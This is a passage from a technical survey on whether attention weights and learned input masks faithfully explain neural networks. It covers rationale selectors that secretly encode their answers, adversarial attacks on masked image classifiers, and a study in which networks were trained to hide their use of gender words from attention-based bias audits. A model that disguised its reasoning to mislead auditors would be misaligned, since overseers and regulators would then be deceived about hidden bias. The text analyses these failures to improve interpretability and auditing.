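In a transformer, each word has its own query, so the weights depend on more than the vector they multiply. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, one layer after another, and performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including tasks on single texts. The weights in these models clearly matter, but a model with over a thousand heads has over a thousand masks, and the practical problem is how to turn them into one explanation.

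Researchers usually average attention weights across heads. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report that this works well for some language models and very badly for others. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the distances of an American football player's field goals. One head in layer 19 attends to the three correct distances in the source text, while two other heads attend to apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

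Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. For a source $s$, such as a word or a sentence in the prompt, it calculates

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. Suppose a model had two heads. The first puts a weight of 0.5 on sentence A and 0.1 on sentence B, and the second puts 0.1 on A and 0.7 on B. Averaging the two heads would rank B higher, at 0.4 against 0.3. If removing text showed that only the first head was informative, coefficients of 1 and 0 would rank A higher, at 0.5 against 0.1.

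To learn the coefficients, the researchers block each source token with probability one half, by preventing every head from attending to it, and record how likely the model still is to produce its original answer. They choose the coefficients so that the sum of the remaining tokens' scores predicts this likelihood as well as possible. With 2,000 examples and 32 random sets of blocked tokens for each, training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. They can then apply the same coefficients to new texts without blocking any more tokens.

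The researchers tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions and summarized news from a given text, and on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. They measured how much less likely the answer became when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals.

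AT2 consistently beat both the average of all heads and a gradient method. It performed about as well as a method that fits a new linear model for every answer, much as LIME does. That method needs at least 32 extra runs of the language model per answer, while AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a head's usefulness seems fairly stable across texts.

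AT2's scores also helped a model answer questions in HotpotQA, where each question comes with several passages, of which only two are relevant. Discarding the passages that AT2 scored as less important and running the model again improved its answers more than using averaged attention to choose which passages to discard.

These results support a narrower claim than the one Jain and Wallace attacked. Attention weights can be used to predict the effect of removing parts of the text, if someone first measures which heads are informative. AT2 can discard a head that mostly attends to an attention sink by giving it a coefficient near zero. But each head has only one coefficient, so AT2 cannot correct for differences between the value vectors of individual words within a head. Its scores are also a post-hoc explanation, even though it calculates them from built-in masks.

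Liu and colleagues' point also applies here. AT2 learns from removals, and both tests measure the effects of removals, so the tests favor it over a method based on gradients. The result is still informative, because the tests used new examples and the averaged weights often failed them. But a high score identifies text whose removal would change the model's output, which may differ from text that supports the answer. A model can depend on a misleading passage, and removing a correct passage may have no effect if the model learned the fact in training.

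*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to models that reason about images. The method averages each head's attention weights between a region of the image and a stretch of the model's reasoning. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads yields 1,152 numbers for each pair, and a trained estimator uses them to predict the effect of blocking that region. The model already computes these weights as it writes, so collecting them takes almost no extra computation, and the attribution can appear alongside the reasoning. The researchers take the numbers only from cases in which the model's final answer was correct, so the estimator learns nothing from the attention patterns behind wrong answers, which often most need explaining.

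## Masks that encode the answer, and masks trained to mislead

A hard mask on the input removes words before a network can mix or amplify them, which a soft mask cannot guarantee. In a selector-predictor model, the selector reads the whole input to choose this mask, and the predictor receives only the remaining words.

### How the two networks train together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design for text. The selector computes a probability of keeping each word, and a random draw from these probabilities gives the hard mask $z$, with 1 for a kept word and 0 for a removed one. The training data do not mark which words the selector should keep. Training adjusts both networks to lower the average of this cost:

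$$\text{cost} = \|\text{pred}(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the error of a prediction made from the kept words alone. The sparsity penalty adds $\lambda_1$ for every kept word. The last term adds $\lambda_2$ for every change between kept and removed words, so it is smaller when the kept words form phrases. Four kept words add $4\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$ if they form one phrase in the middle of a text, and $4\lambda_1 + 8\lambda_2$ if they are isolated.

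An all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient, so Lei and colleagues sampled a few masks for each text, computed the training loss for each, and made the selector more likely to choose the masks with lower loss. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) replaces this procedure with a gate that has a usable gradient because it can take any value from 0 to 1, including exactly 0.

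Lei and colleagues tested their model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Annotators had marked which sentences in 994 reviews discussed each aspect, which allowed a test of the masks' plausibility but not their faithfulness. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96.3% of the words it kept were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a soft mask that highlighted about as much text. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%.

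Two later methods, L2X and INVASE, apply the same idea to images and patient records as well as text. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write their shared objective in roughly this form:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid x_S) - \lambda\, |S|\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of kept features, and $q$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label $y$. In $x_S$, a placeholder such as 0 replaces every removed feature. INVASE uses the penalty $\lambda |S|$, while L2X limits the number of kept features in advance. Both methods can also explain an existing model if the predictor learns to reproduce that model's outputs.

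The main attraction of the design is the guarantee that a removed word contributes nothing to the predictor's calculation, which *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls "certification of exclusion". The guarantee doesn't extend to the selector, which reads the whole text, so a removed word can still affect the output by changing which other words remain.

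### One word for positive, two for negative

Zheng and colleagues describe a model in which the selection alone encodes the prediction. The selector runs an ordinary classifier on the whole review, then keeps only the first word if the result is positive, or the first two words if it is negative. The predictor learns to recover the classifier's result from the words that were kept.

Given "The film was a delight", the selector passes on "The". Given "The plot makes no sense", it passes on "The plot". The predictor can then classify each review by counting the words it receives, and the model is as accurate as the original classifier. The guarantee about excluded words still holds, because the predictor never received "delight". But "delight" may have determined the prediction through the selector, and the word "The" does not explain that prediction.

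Readers would soon notice a problem with this model, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. The selector keeps the three most positive words in the review if the hidden classifier returns "positive", and the three most negative otherwise. Suppose a review praises the cast and complains about the script, and the classifier returns "negative". The selection shows only complaints, which makes the review look entirely negative, but the selector removed the praise after the classifier had decided. A single network could learn to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, and its architecture would then hide the two stages.

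Common tests of an explanation would not expose the scheme. Sufficiency, for example, measures how much the probability of the predicted class changes when the model receives only the selected words. Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, measured an average drop of 5.8 percentage points for a model of Lei and colleagues' type on film reviews, which is a good result. A coded selection would also do well, because the predictor needs only the code. Requiring the selector to keep all the relevant words doesn't help either. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the selector could keep them and add the cue of one or two opening words, and the predictor could use only the cue.

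Jacovi and Goldberg had already described two related failures. In a Trojan explanation, the selected text carries information in a form that readers would not notice. A dominant selector makes the decision, and the predictor merely repeats it. Zheng and colleagues attribute both failures to nobody understanding how the selector works. They want the selector to gather evidence for every class and let the predictor weigh it, but checking this would require explaining the selector.

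### The position of a single pixel

Zheng and colleagues designed their example by hand, but Jethani and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce such codes unintentionally. They trained L2X on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and let the selector keep one pixel per image. The system recognized 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all 784 pixels.

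The brightness of one pixel cannot identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the pixel it kept. That pixel can be in any of 784 positions, and ten would be enough to encode the ten digits.

Jethani and colleagues proved that the objective favours masks that encode the answer. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can reserve one position for each class, and the predictor can be perfectly accurate with at most one feature. A selection that does not encode the label incurs a larger penalty for the same accuracy if it needs more features. When the label is uncertain, different combinations of kept features can represent different sets of class probabilities, and even 11 features allow 2,048 combinations.

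Training doesn't always reach this optimum. On MNIST, INVASE kept mostly the same pixels for every digit. BASE-X, a jointly trained baseline that Jethani and colleagues built, marked some digits, such as 1 and 7, by keeping few pixels or none. A penalty for scattered selections, like the one Lei and colleagues used, would not prevent masks from encoding the answer, because the position of a selected phrase can signal the answer just as the position of a single word can.

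### Features that decide which rule applies

A selector can also leave out a feature that matters in every case. Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which each example has 11 random numbers. If $x_{11}$ is negative, the label depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$. Otherwise, it depends on $x_3$ to $x_6$. Every label therefore depends on $x_{11}$, but the selector can omit it by keeping $\{x_1, x_2\}$ in the first case and $\{x_3, \dots, x_6\}$ in the second. The chosen set reveals to the predictor which rule applies, so leaving out $x_{11}$ lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy.

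Jethani and colleagues call $x_{11}$ a control flow feature and prove that the best solution under the objective omits such features whenever each branch uses a distinct set of features. In their medical example, if a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, which is a sign of heart injury, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. In the abnormal case, an explanation could highlight the heart imaging and omit the blood test that made it relevant.

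On three artificial datasets of this kind, L2X included $x_{11}$ in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, although the proof implies that they should never include it. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to INVASE's training stopping short of the optimum and to L2X selecting a fixed number of features, which may leave room for an extra one.

### A predictor trained on random masks

Both failures require the predictor to learn what the selector's choices mean. Jethani and colleagues therefore designed REAL-X, which trains the predictor separately. A random mask removes each feature with probability one half, and the predictor learns to estimate the label from the values that remain. Because the masks are random, the positions of the kept features carry no information about the label. The selector then learns which features help this predictor, with the usual penalty for keeping too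 many.

The researchers used a second predictor of this kind, EVAL-X, to test other methods' selections. Training a new model on those selections would not work as a test, because the new model could learn the code too. The table gives accuracy on MNIST.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
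| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Under EVAL-X, accuracy from the single pixels L2X selected was little better than guessing among ten digits. Results were similar for 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of the X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, while BASE-X, INVASE and L2X averaged 2.29, 2.85 and 3.57.

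The comparison on MNIST favors REAL-X because EVAL-X and REAL-X's predictor are trained in the same way. EVAL-X also learns from masks that keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 350, so an image with one visible pixel is unlike anything in its training. Some of L2X's drop could come from this mismatch, though Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against separate models trained for individual sets of features and found similar results. The artificial data give more direct evidence because the correct features are known. REAL-X included $x_{11}$ every time, but it also kept more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selection on one dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

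### Poor selections that reinforce themselves

Joint training can also settle on weak evidence when the mask doesn't encode the answer. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this problem interlocking and illustrates it with a two-sentence text whose first sentence is more informative. Suppose the selector starts by keeping only the second sentence, and the predictor learns to use it. If the selector then selects the first sentence, the predictor predicts poorly from it, so the loss rises and training pushes the selector back to the second. As a result, the predictor isn't trained on the more informative sentence.

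They illustrate it with a table of losses. A predictor fitted to the first sentence has a loss of 1 on that sentence and 20 on the second. A predictor fitted to the second sentence has a loss of 2 on that one and 10 on the first. If the selector keeps the first sentence with probability $p$, and the predictor is whichever of the two does better, the average loss is

$$L(p) = \min(20 - 19p,\; 2 + 8p)$$

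The loss rises from 2 at $p = 0$ to a peak of 7.3 at $p = 2/3$, then falls to 1 at $p = 1$. A selector that starts out keeping the better sentence 60% of the time has $p$ below 2/3, so each small step that reduces the loss also lowers $p$, until the selector always keeps the worse sentence.

The problem is general because, for any fixed predictor, the average loss is a linear function of the selector's probabilities. Taking the lowest loss across all predictors gives a concave curve, which can have several low points at its ends where training can get stuck. With soft weights, the researchers proved that the curve is convex under certain conditions, so training should avoid this problem. The curve's lowest point may still give more weight to the less informative sentence, because a predictor with soft weights benefits from receiving both sentences.

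The researchers tried to provoke interlocking by adding a comma or a full stop to the start of each beer review. The mark matched the review's label 80% of the time, so it was a useful clue but weaker than the sentences about the beer's aroma. A model like that of Lei and colleagues then chose the first sentence in 99.9% of the test reviews, although that sentence discussed aroma in only 0.5% of them. Its accuracy was 83.3%, and the same method reached 84.2% on unaltered reviews, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

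These selections may well contain what the predictor used, unlike the single pixel on MNIST. They explain the reviewer's rating poorly but could be faithful explanations of a poorly trained model. A doctor or scientist who uses a selector to learn what matters in the data would be misled either way.

The proposed remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, weighted by the selector's probabilities. The selector learns to reduce both this predictor's loss and the disagreement between the two predictors. After training, only the predictor with the hard mask is used. In the punctuation test for aroma, the F1 score of the selected words against human annotations rose from 3.4 to 53.2. On unaltered reviews, the score rose from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate but hardly changed for appearance, where the researchers had seen no severe interlocking.

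A2R failed in one of the harder tests, in which the researchers first trained the predictor for 20 rounds on the opening sentences alone. The selector went on choosing those sentences for 97% of the palate reviews. A version guided only by the soft predictor also failed, so the researchers suspect that the early training left the predictor with gradients too small to learn from. A2R also has no specific safeguard against codes, since both predictors still depend on the same selector's output.

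### Random values in place of removed features

REAL-X prevents masks from encoding the answer by training the mask generator and the predictor separately, and its predictor must handle any possible set of features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training and changes what the predictor receives in place of a removed feature.

They study switch features, which matter only through the range their value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. A selector can remove the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that the placeholder 0 means "warm". The explanation for a warm day then omits the temperature. This encoding works even if both branches use the same other features, because the predictor can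 identify the branch from the placeholder alone. The problem is therefore broader than the one Jethani and colleagues proved.

Ellinson and colleagues show that a system can omit a switch feature at least as often as its most common range occurs, with no loss of accuracy. With two equally likely ranges, that means at least half the time. They show only that such a system exists, and training may produce a code that omits the switch more or less often. On artificial data with $x_{11}$ as the switch, INVASE included it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. If INVASE had always included it, it would have found at least 99.8% of the relevant features instead of 83% to 90%, so the omitted switch accounts for nearly all its misses. In a separate run with slightly correlated features, INVASE included the switch in 6% of cases.

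Hide&Seek replaces part of each feature with a random value:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

Here $m_j$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $\hat{x}_j$ is the value of the same feature in a randomly chosen training example. If the gate on temperature is 0, the predictor receives the temperature of some other day. That value looks like any other temperature, so it cannot signal "warm" the way a fixed 0 can. The loss is the prediction error plus a penalty on the average gate. The penalty grows during training so that the system learns to predict before it has to lower the gates.

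The method included $x_{11}$ in nearly all cases, with a median inclusion rate of 100% over 20 runs, the same as REAL-X. Training and explaining took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

The proof that no information can leak applies to an idealized version, with a hard mask and replacement values drawn to fit the remaining features. The actual method draws each replacement independently, so a predictor could learn to detect unlikely combinations, such as 30°C on a day with high sales of hot chocolate, and use them as a signal. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this even at a correlation of 0.9 between features, where the method still included the switch in 99.4% of cases. But their networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and a larger predictor might be better at detecting such combinations.

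Results on real features were less consistent. On credit card records with artificial labels, Hide&Seek found 67% of the relevant features in one task where INVASE found all of them. In the three tasks with a switch feature, Hide&Seek had the best F1 scores of the three methods tested, from 71 to 81, although 28% to 39% of the features it chose were irrelevant.

Hide&Seek also can't guarantee that a feature missing from the explanation had no influence on the output, because its mask is soft. It counts a feature as unimportant if the gate is 0.5 or less, but with a gate of 0.4, the value that reaches the predictor still has a correlation of about 0.55 with the original. Training pushes gates toward 0, but a user who needs a guarantee would have to check the actual gate values.

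### Attention trained away from chosen words

In all these cases, the misleading mask was a side effect of training. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced one on purpose. They trained networks with soft masks to put little attention weight on a list of forbidden words while still using those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training, by contrast, only pushed a mask away from another network's mask. The added penalty is

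$$R = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\right)$$

where $I$ is the set of forbidden words and $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on word $i$. If those words have half the total weight, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$, and at 1% it is only $0.01\lambda$. Nothing in this formula penalizes the network for using the words, so training can satisfy it by moving the weight elsewhere.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers removed most female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data so that gender would be a useful clue, then forbade words such as "she" and "Mr." Another task was to predict the person's gender, with labels taken from the pronouns. For sentiment, they joined each film review to an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia and forbade the review, which contained all the useful information. The last task was to predict admission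 to graduate school from reference letters, with the student's rank and percentile forbidden.

The table gives results for $\lambda = 0.1$. "Separate words" again means no mixing before the mask. The first column of numbers is for networks that never received the forbidden words.

| Task and network | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, normal training | Weight on the words | Accuracy with the penalty | Weight on the words |
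|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, separate words | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| Surgeon or physician, recurrent | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender, separate words | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 3.4% |
| Gender, recurrent | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | below 0.000001% |
| Sentiment, separate words | 48.9% | 70.7% | 48.4% | 67.9% | 36.4% |
| Sentiment, recurrent | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
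| Reference letters, separate words | 74.2% | 77.5% | 2.3% | 76.8% | 0.5% |

The clearest case is the recurrent gender network, which classified every biography correctly even though its mask gave the pronouns essentially no weight. The networks without pronouns were far less accurate. The manipulation was less successful for sentiment, where the recurrent network lost more than half of the accuracy it had gained from the reviews. With a penalty ten times as strong, the network with separate words reduced the weight on the reviews to 8.7%, but its accuracy fell to 48.4%, no better than chance.

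Pruthi and colleagues found several ways the networks got around the penalty. Recurrent networks passed the information to the vectors at neighbouring words, which the penalty did not cover. Where the words could not exchange information, the networks tended to make the forbidden words' vectors longer. For example, the stronger penalty lowered the weight on gender words in the occupation task from 51.4% to 1.3%. If nothing else changed, vectors about 40 times as long would make up for this. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, could reveal the use of longer vectors but not the passing of information to neighbouring words. Other workarounds varied with the networks' random starting values.

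A more careful auditor might check each of BERT's heads instead of the average, so the researchers designed a second penalty that applies to whichever head puts the most weight on the forbidden words.

Participants in a study saw masks from the occupation models and were asked whether the models relied on gender. The manipulated masks led people to believe that the models did not, even though they were heavily biased. An employer or regulator who used attention to check a hiring system for bias could make the same mistake. Other researchers had already used attention on gender words to study bias in occupation classifiers.

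### What deliberate manipulation shows about ordinary training

These networks show that a model can rely heavily on a word while giving it a low attention weight. Attention masks therefore can't prove that a model is fair when its developer controls the training and has a reason to hide something. An auditor could get better evidence by removing or swapping the gender words and checking whether the predictions change.

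The experiment does not show that ordinary training hides information in this way. Without the penalty, training does not particularly reward moving weight off the words a network uses, and the table suggests that the weight usually stays there. In the occupation task, gender words made up 6.5% of the text and received about half the weight. In the gender identification task, they received nearly all of it. An honest developer looking at these masks would have noticed the problem.

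The reference letters are less reassuring. Under normal training, ranks and percentiles received only 2.3% of the weight, yet networks that had them were about 3 percentage points more accurate than networks without them. That weight was slightly more than their 1.6% share of the text, but a reader of the heatmap could easily have overlooked them.

Developers may apply a similar pressure without meaning to deceive anyone. Pruthi and colleagues mention efforts to improve predictions by training attention to match the words people look at when they read. If people ignore a word that the network finds useful, this training will lower the word's weight whether or not the network stops using it. The same could happen if a company trained many models and released the one with the most sensible-looking masks. In both cases developers are partly optimizing how the mask looks, which makes it weaker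 evidence of how the network works. How much either practice distorts masks is an open question.

With selectors, however, the ordinary training objective already rewards hiding information in the mask. A developer who trains a selector and predictor together therefore has to test whether the mask encodes the answer, even if nobody intended it to.

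## Whether masking makes a network harder to fool

A mask can make a network harder to fool even if it explains the network poorly, and Jetley and colleagues expected their masks to make networks harder to fool. Earlier researchers had traced the success of adversarial attacks to features irrelevant to the true class, and had made networks more robust by masking the features an attack was likely to use. Jetley and colleagues masked locations in the image instead. If a network gives little weight to the grass behind a bird, an attacker should gain little by altering the grass.

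Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* that attacks on MNIST's images of handwritten digits spread noise over the black background as well as the white digit. Rounding every pixel to black or white removes almost all of this noise and makes even an ordinarily trained network highly robust, but it does little for more complex images, such as those in CIFAR-10. Vaishnavi and colleagues suspected that rounding works on MNIST because it restores the background to plain black. If so, blacking out the background of a photograph should help too.

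### Small changes add up inside the mask

In the earlier linear example, an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.007$ could move the score of an image with 150,528 entries by about 10.5. To add a mask, divide that image into 16 squares of 9,408 entries each. The score of a square is the weighted sum of its entries, and the class score averages the squares with attention weights $a_i$:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$$

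If the mask stays fixed, the largest shift an attacker can cause is

$$\Delta s = \sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i \, \epsilon \sum_j |w_j| = \epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

The shift doesn't depend on the attention weights because they sum to 1. Suppose each $w_j$ has size 0.16. If the mask gives equal attention to all 16 squares, every entry has an effective weight of 0.01, as before, and the shift is 10.5. If the mask instead puts half its weight on each of two squares, the attacker can use only an eighth of the entries, but each one counts eight times as much, so the shift is still 10.5.

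The mask may nevertheless protect the network by raising the score of the clean image. Suppose this score is 3 under equal attention and all the evidence lies in the two squares. The mask raises the score to 24, and a shift of 10.5 can no longer make it negative. If the evidence is instead spread evenly over the image, the score stays at 3 and the attack succeeds as easily as before. With this kind of mask, the protection comes from leaving out squares that hold no evidence, not from the smaller area itself.

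A mask that blacks out pixels without rescaling the others can reduce the shift. If it keeps two squares and each entry's effective weight stays at 0.01, the shift falls to 1.3. But a network with fewer useful pixels may learn larger weights during training to reach the same confidence.

Woods and colleagues measured how well this kind of addition describes a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The slope of an output with respect to one input entry had an average size of 0.051. Perturbations that made the network clearly favour a wrong class typically changed each entry by 0.0033 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. If every change pushed in the most harmful direction, the combined fall in the true class's output and rise in the wrong one's would be at most about 50.7:

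$$2 \times 150{,}528 \times 0.0033 \times 0.051 \approx 50.7$$

The actual change averaged 26.1. That is more than enough, since an output of 10, with 0 for each of the other 999 classes, already gives a confidence of 95.7%. The slopes were also very uneven. The steepest slope in an image averaged 3.9, more than 70 times the overall mean, so an attacker who can alter only part of an image may still find very sensitive pixels in that part.

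### FGSM on photographs of birds

Jetley and colleagues tested the plain VGG network and their version with two masks on photographs of 200 bird species. They attacked each network with FGSM, the single-step attack, and recorded how often the predicted species changed. The perturbation size in the table is the largest change to any pixel value, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Perturbation size | Fooling rate, plain VGG | Fooling rate, two masks | Difference in points |
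|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.58% | 53.78% | −4.80 |
| 2 | 78.27% | 76.00% | −2.27 |
| 4 | 89.99% | 89.90% | −0.09 |
| 8 | 94.89% | 95.27% | +0.38 |
| 16 | 96.46% | 97.60% | +1.14 |

The masked network was a little harder to fool with the smallest perturbations and slightly easier with the largest. Even with perturbations of size 1, FGSM changed more than half of its predictions. Jetley and colleagues claim only "limited resistance" at low and moderate perturbation sizes.

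The masks may not be responsible even for the 4.8 points. The masked network also had extra layers and a finer grid, and it made fewer errors on clean bird images. A more accurate network may have fewer predictions that are close to changing. The table also omits the variation between training runs, which the researchers report for their accuracy figures.

The photographs were also a poor test of whether masking makes a network harder to fool, because Jetley and colleagues had cropped them to the bird. Most of each image therefore probably contained evidence about the species, and the linear example predicts that masking helps little when that is so. Uncropped photographs would have been a fairer test because they gave the masks more background to suppress.

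A stronger attack such as PGD would succeed at least as often as each column shows, and it could widen, close or reverse the gap between the networks.

### Attacks confined to important regions

Woods and colleagues wrote that networks with attention masks remain vulnerable to attacks "which exploit only a small portion of the masked region". They cited the bird test, which they fairly described as showing very marginal benefits, but that test doesn't show that an attack can succeed by exploiting only a small portion of the region. FGSM changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full budget, and Jetley and colleagues measured only how often the label changed. To support the claim, researchers would have to confine an attack to part of the attended region and show that it still worked.

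Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, came close to this with ordinary convolutional networks. They computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for the true class and changed only the pixels where it exceeded a threshold, with larger changes where the heatmap was brighter. The attack succeeded on 99.89% of the CIFAR-10 images and 99.80% of the ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly. The changes were too slight to see. On CIFAR-10 their size, measured as the square root of the summed squares, was 0.40, against 0.49 for C&W, an attack designed to find small perturbations over the whole image.

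The region was not small, however. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed 2,333 of the 3,072 values in an image, about three quarters. On ImageNet, it changed roughly half as many values as C&W did. Qian and colleagues report that a higher threshold shrank the region without reducing the attack's success rate. That finding fits Woods and colleagues' claim better than the main results do.

They also checked whether the region mattered for classification. Blacking out everything else in the CIFAR-10 images reduced accuracy by no more than 3%, while blacking out the region itself reduced it by at least 60%. These results support the heatmaps as a guide to what the networks used. The results do not show that the region was easier to attack than another of the same size, because they did not run the same attack on the remaining pixels.

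*DDSA* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The attack's success rate stayed very high as the attacked area shrank from 100% to 40% of the image. Whatever the size of the area, perturbations guided by the method also raised the classifier's loss more than perturbations placed without it, so which pixels were attacked seems to have mattered, as well as how many.

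Attackers can also succeed by changing pixels outside the important region. Qian and colleagues describe LaVAN, an adversarial patch that covers about 2% of the pixels and none of the main object. It fooled Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, at a very high rate. The patch can change its pixels by any amount, so it can change each one much more than the other attacks can.

All three attacks targeted ordinary networks, and two of them used post-hoc heatmaps. A learned mask changes which features the classifier receives, so its bright areas may behave differently under attack from those of a Grad-CAM heatmap.

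### Object masks supplied in advance

Vaishnavi and colleagues tested the hope more directly by giving a network hard masks, so it did not have to learn where the object was. One set of images came from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The researchers cut out objects from ten classes, such as chairs, cars and sheep, and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The other set contained 43 kinds of German road signs, and a program separated each sign from its surroundings by colour and position. Masking turned every background pixel black, which left about 56% of the pixels in the COCO images and about 25% in the road sign images.

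They trained a VGG network on each version, both normally and with adversarial training, which teaches the network to classify attacked training images correctly. The test attack was ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. It could change only the object's pixels when attacking the masked networks.

| Images and training | Clean accuracy, no mask | Clean accuracy, mask | PGD accuracy, no mask | PGD accuracy, mask |
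|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary | 79.46% | 81.64% | 2.28% | 3.01% |
| COCO, adversarial | 61.51% | 72.92% | 30.80% | 53.62% |
| Road signs, ordinary | 98.04% | 98.04% | 18.69% | 38.38% |
| Road signs, adversarial | 89.54% | 91.20% | 55.25% | 64.57% |

The rows for ordinary training show directly, as the bird test could not, that attacks confined to the part of an image that a mask keeps can sharply reduce accuracy. On COCO, the attacker could not change 44% of each image but still reduced accuracy from 81.64% to 3.01%. On the road signs, changing a quarter of the pixels reduced accuracy by about 60 points. Vaishnavi and colleagues did not test attacks confined to a small portion of the part that a mask keeps.

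On COCO, adversarial training alone raised accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, masking alone by 0.7, and both together by 51.3. Masking was therefore far more useful once the network had learned to resist attacks on the object. On the road signs, adversarial training alone added 36.6 points, masking alone 19.7, and both together 45.9, which is less than the sum of the two separate gains. Adding masking to an adversarially trained network thus raised accuracy under attack by 22.8 points on COCO and 9.3 on the road signs. The paper's conclusion gives these gains as 21.8 and 1.7, which do not match its own results. The 1.7 is the gain in clean accuracy on the road signs.

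Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that masking may help simply by reducing the number of inputs. They cite a theoretical result by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2018) that robustness to gradient attacks is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input entries. Keeping 56% of the pixels would then increase robustness by a factor of 1.3, and keeping 25% would double it. In the linear example, keeping an eighth of the entries would reduce the attacker's shift by a factor of 2.8, which is between no reduction and an eightfold one. The results for ordinary networks fit the theory, since masking helped more on the road signs, where it removed more of the image. But masking helped adversarially trained networks more on COCO, which the theory does not explain.

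The object's outline could explain some of the gain. A black background shows the exact silhouette of the sheep or chair, and an attacker who can change the object's pixels by at most 8/255 cannot hide it. Adversarial training could therefore lead a network to rely on the silhouette. The COCO outlines were also drawn by people who knew what the object was, so the mask itself may help to identify the class, much as a selector's choice of pixels can. Testing a network on the silhouettes alone would show how much of the accuracy they can account for.

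Vaishnavi and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on the benefit of masking, because they assume the object can be found reliably under attack. A network that computes its own mask has to find the object in the altered image.

### Using attacks to test explanations

Woods and colleagues also used attacks to test heatmaps, assuming that a perturbation should mainly change the regions that a reliable explanation marks. They tried this on 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which show a single lung nodule. Their network could mark five points per X-ray, and a nodule counted as found if one of those points was within 2.5 cm of its centre. The network found 66% of the nodules.

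For one X-ray, the regions that LIME selected made no intuitive sense. The Grad-CAM heatmap, which was bright along the high-contrast border of the nodule, looked much better. An imperceptible perturbation completely changed the network's output, but the perturbation's location did not match either explanation. Woods and colleagues concluded that LIME and Grad-CAM do not reliably show the main factors behind the output.

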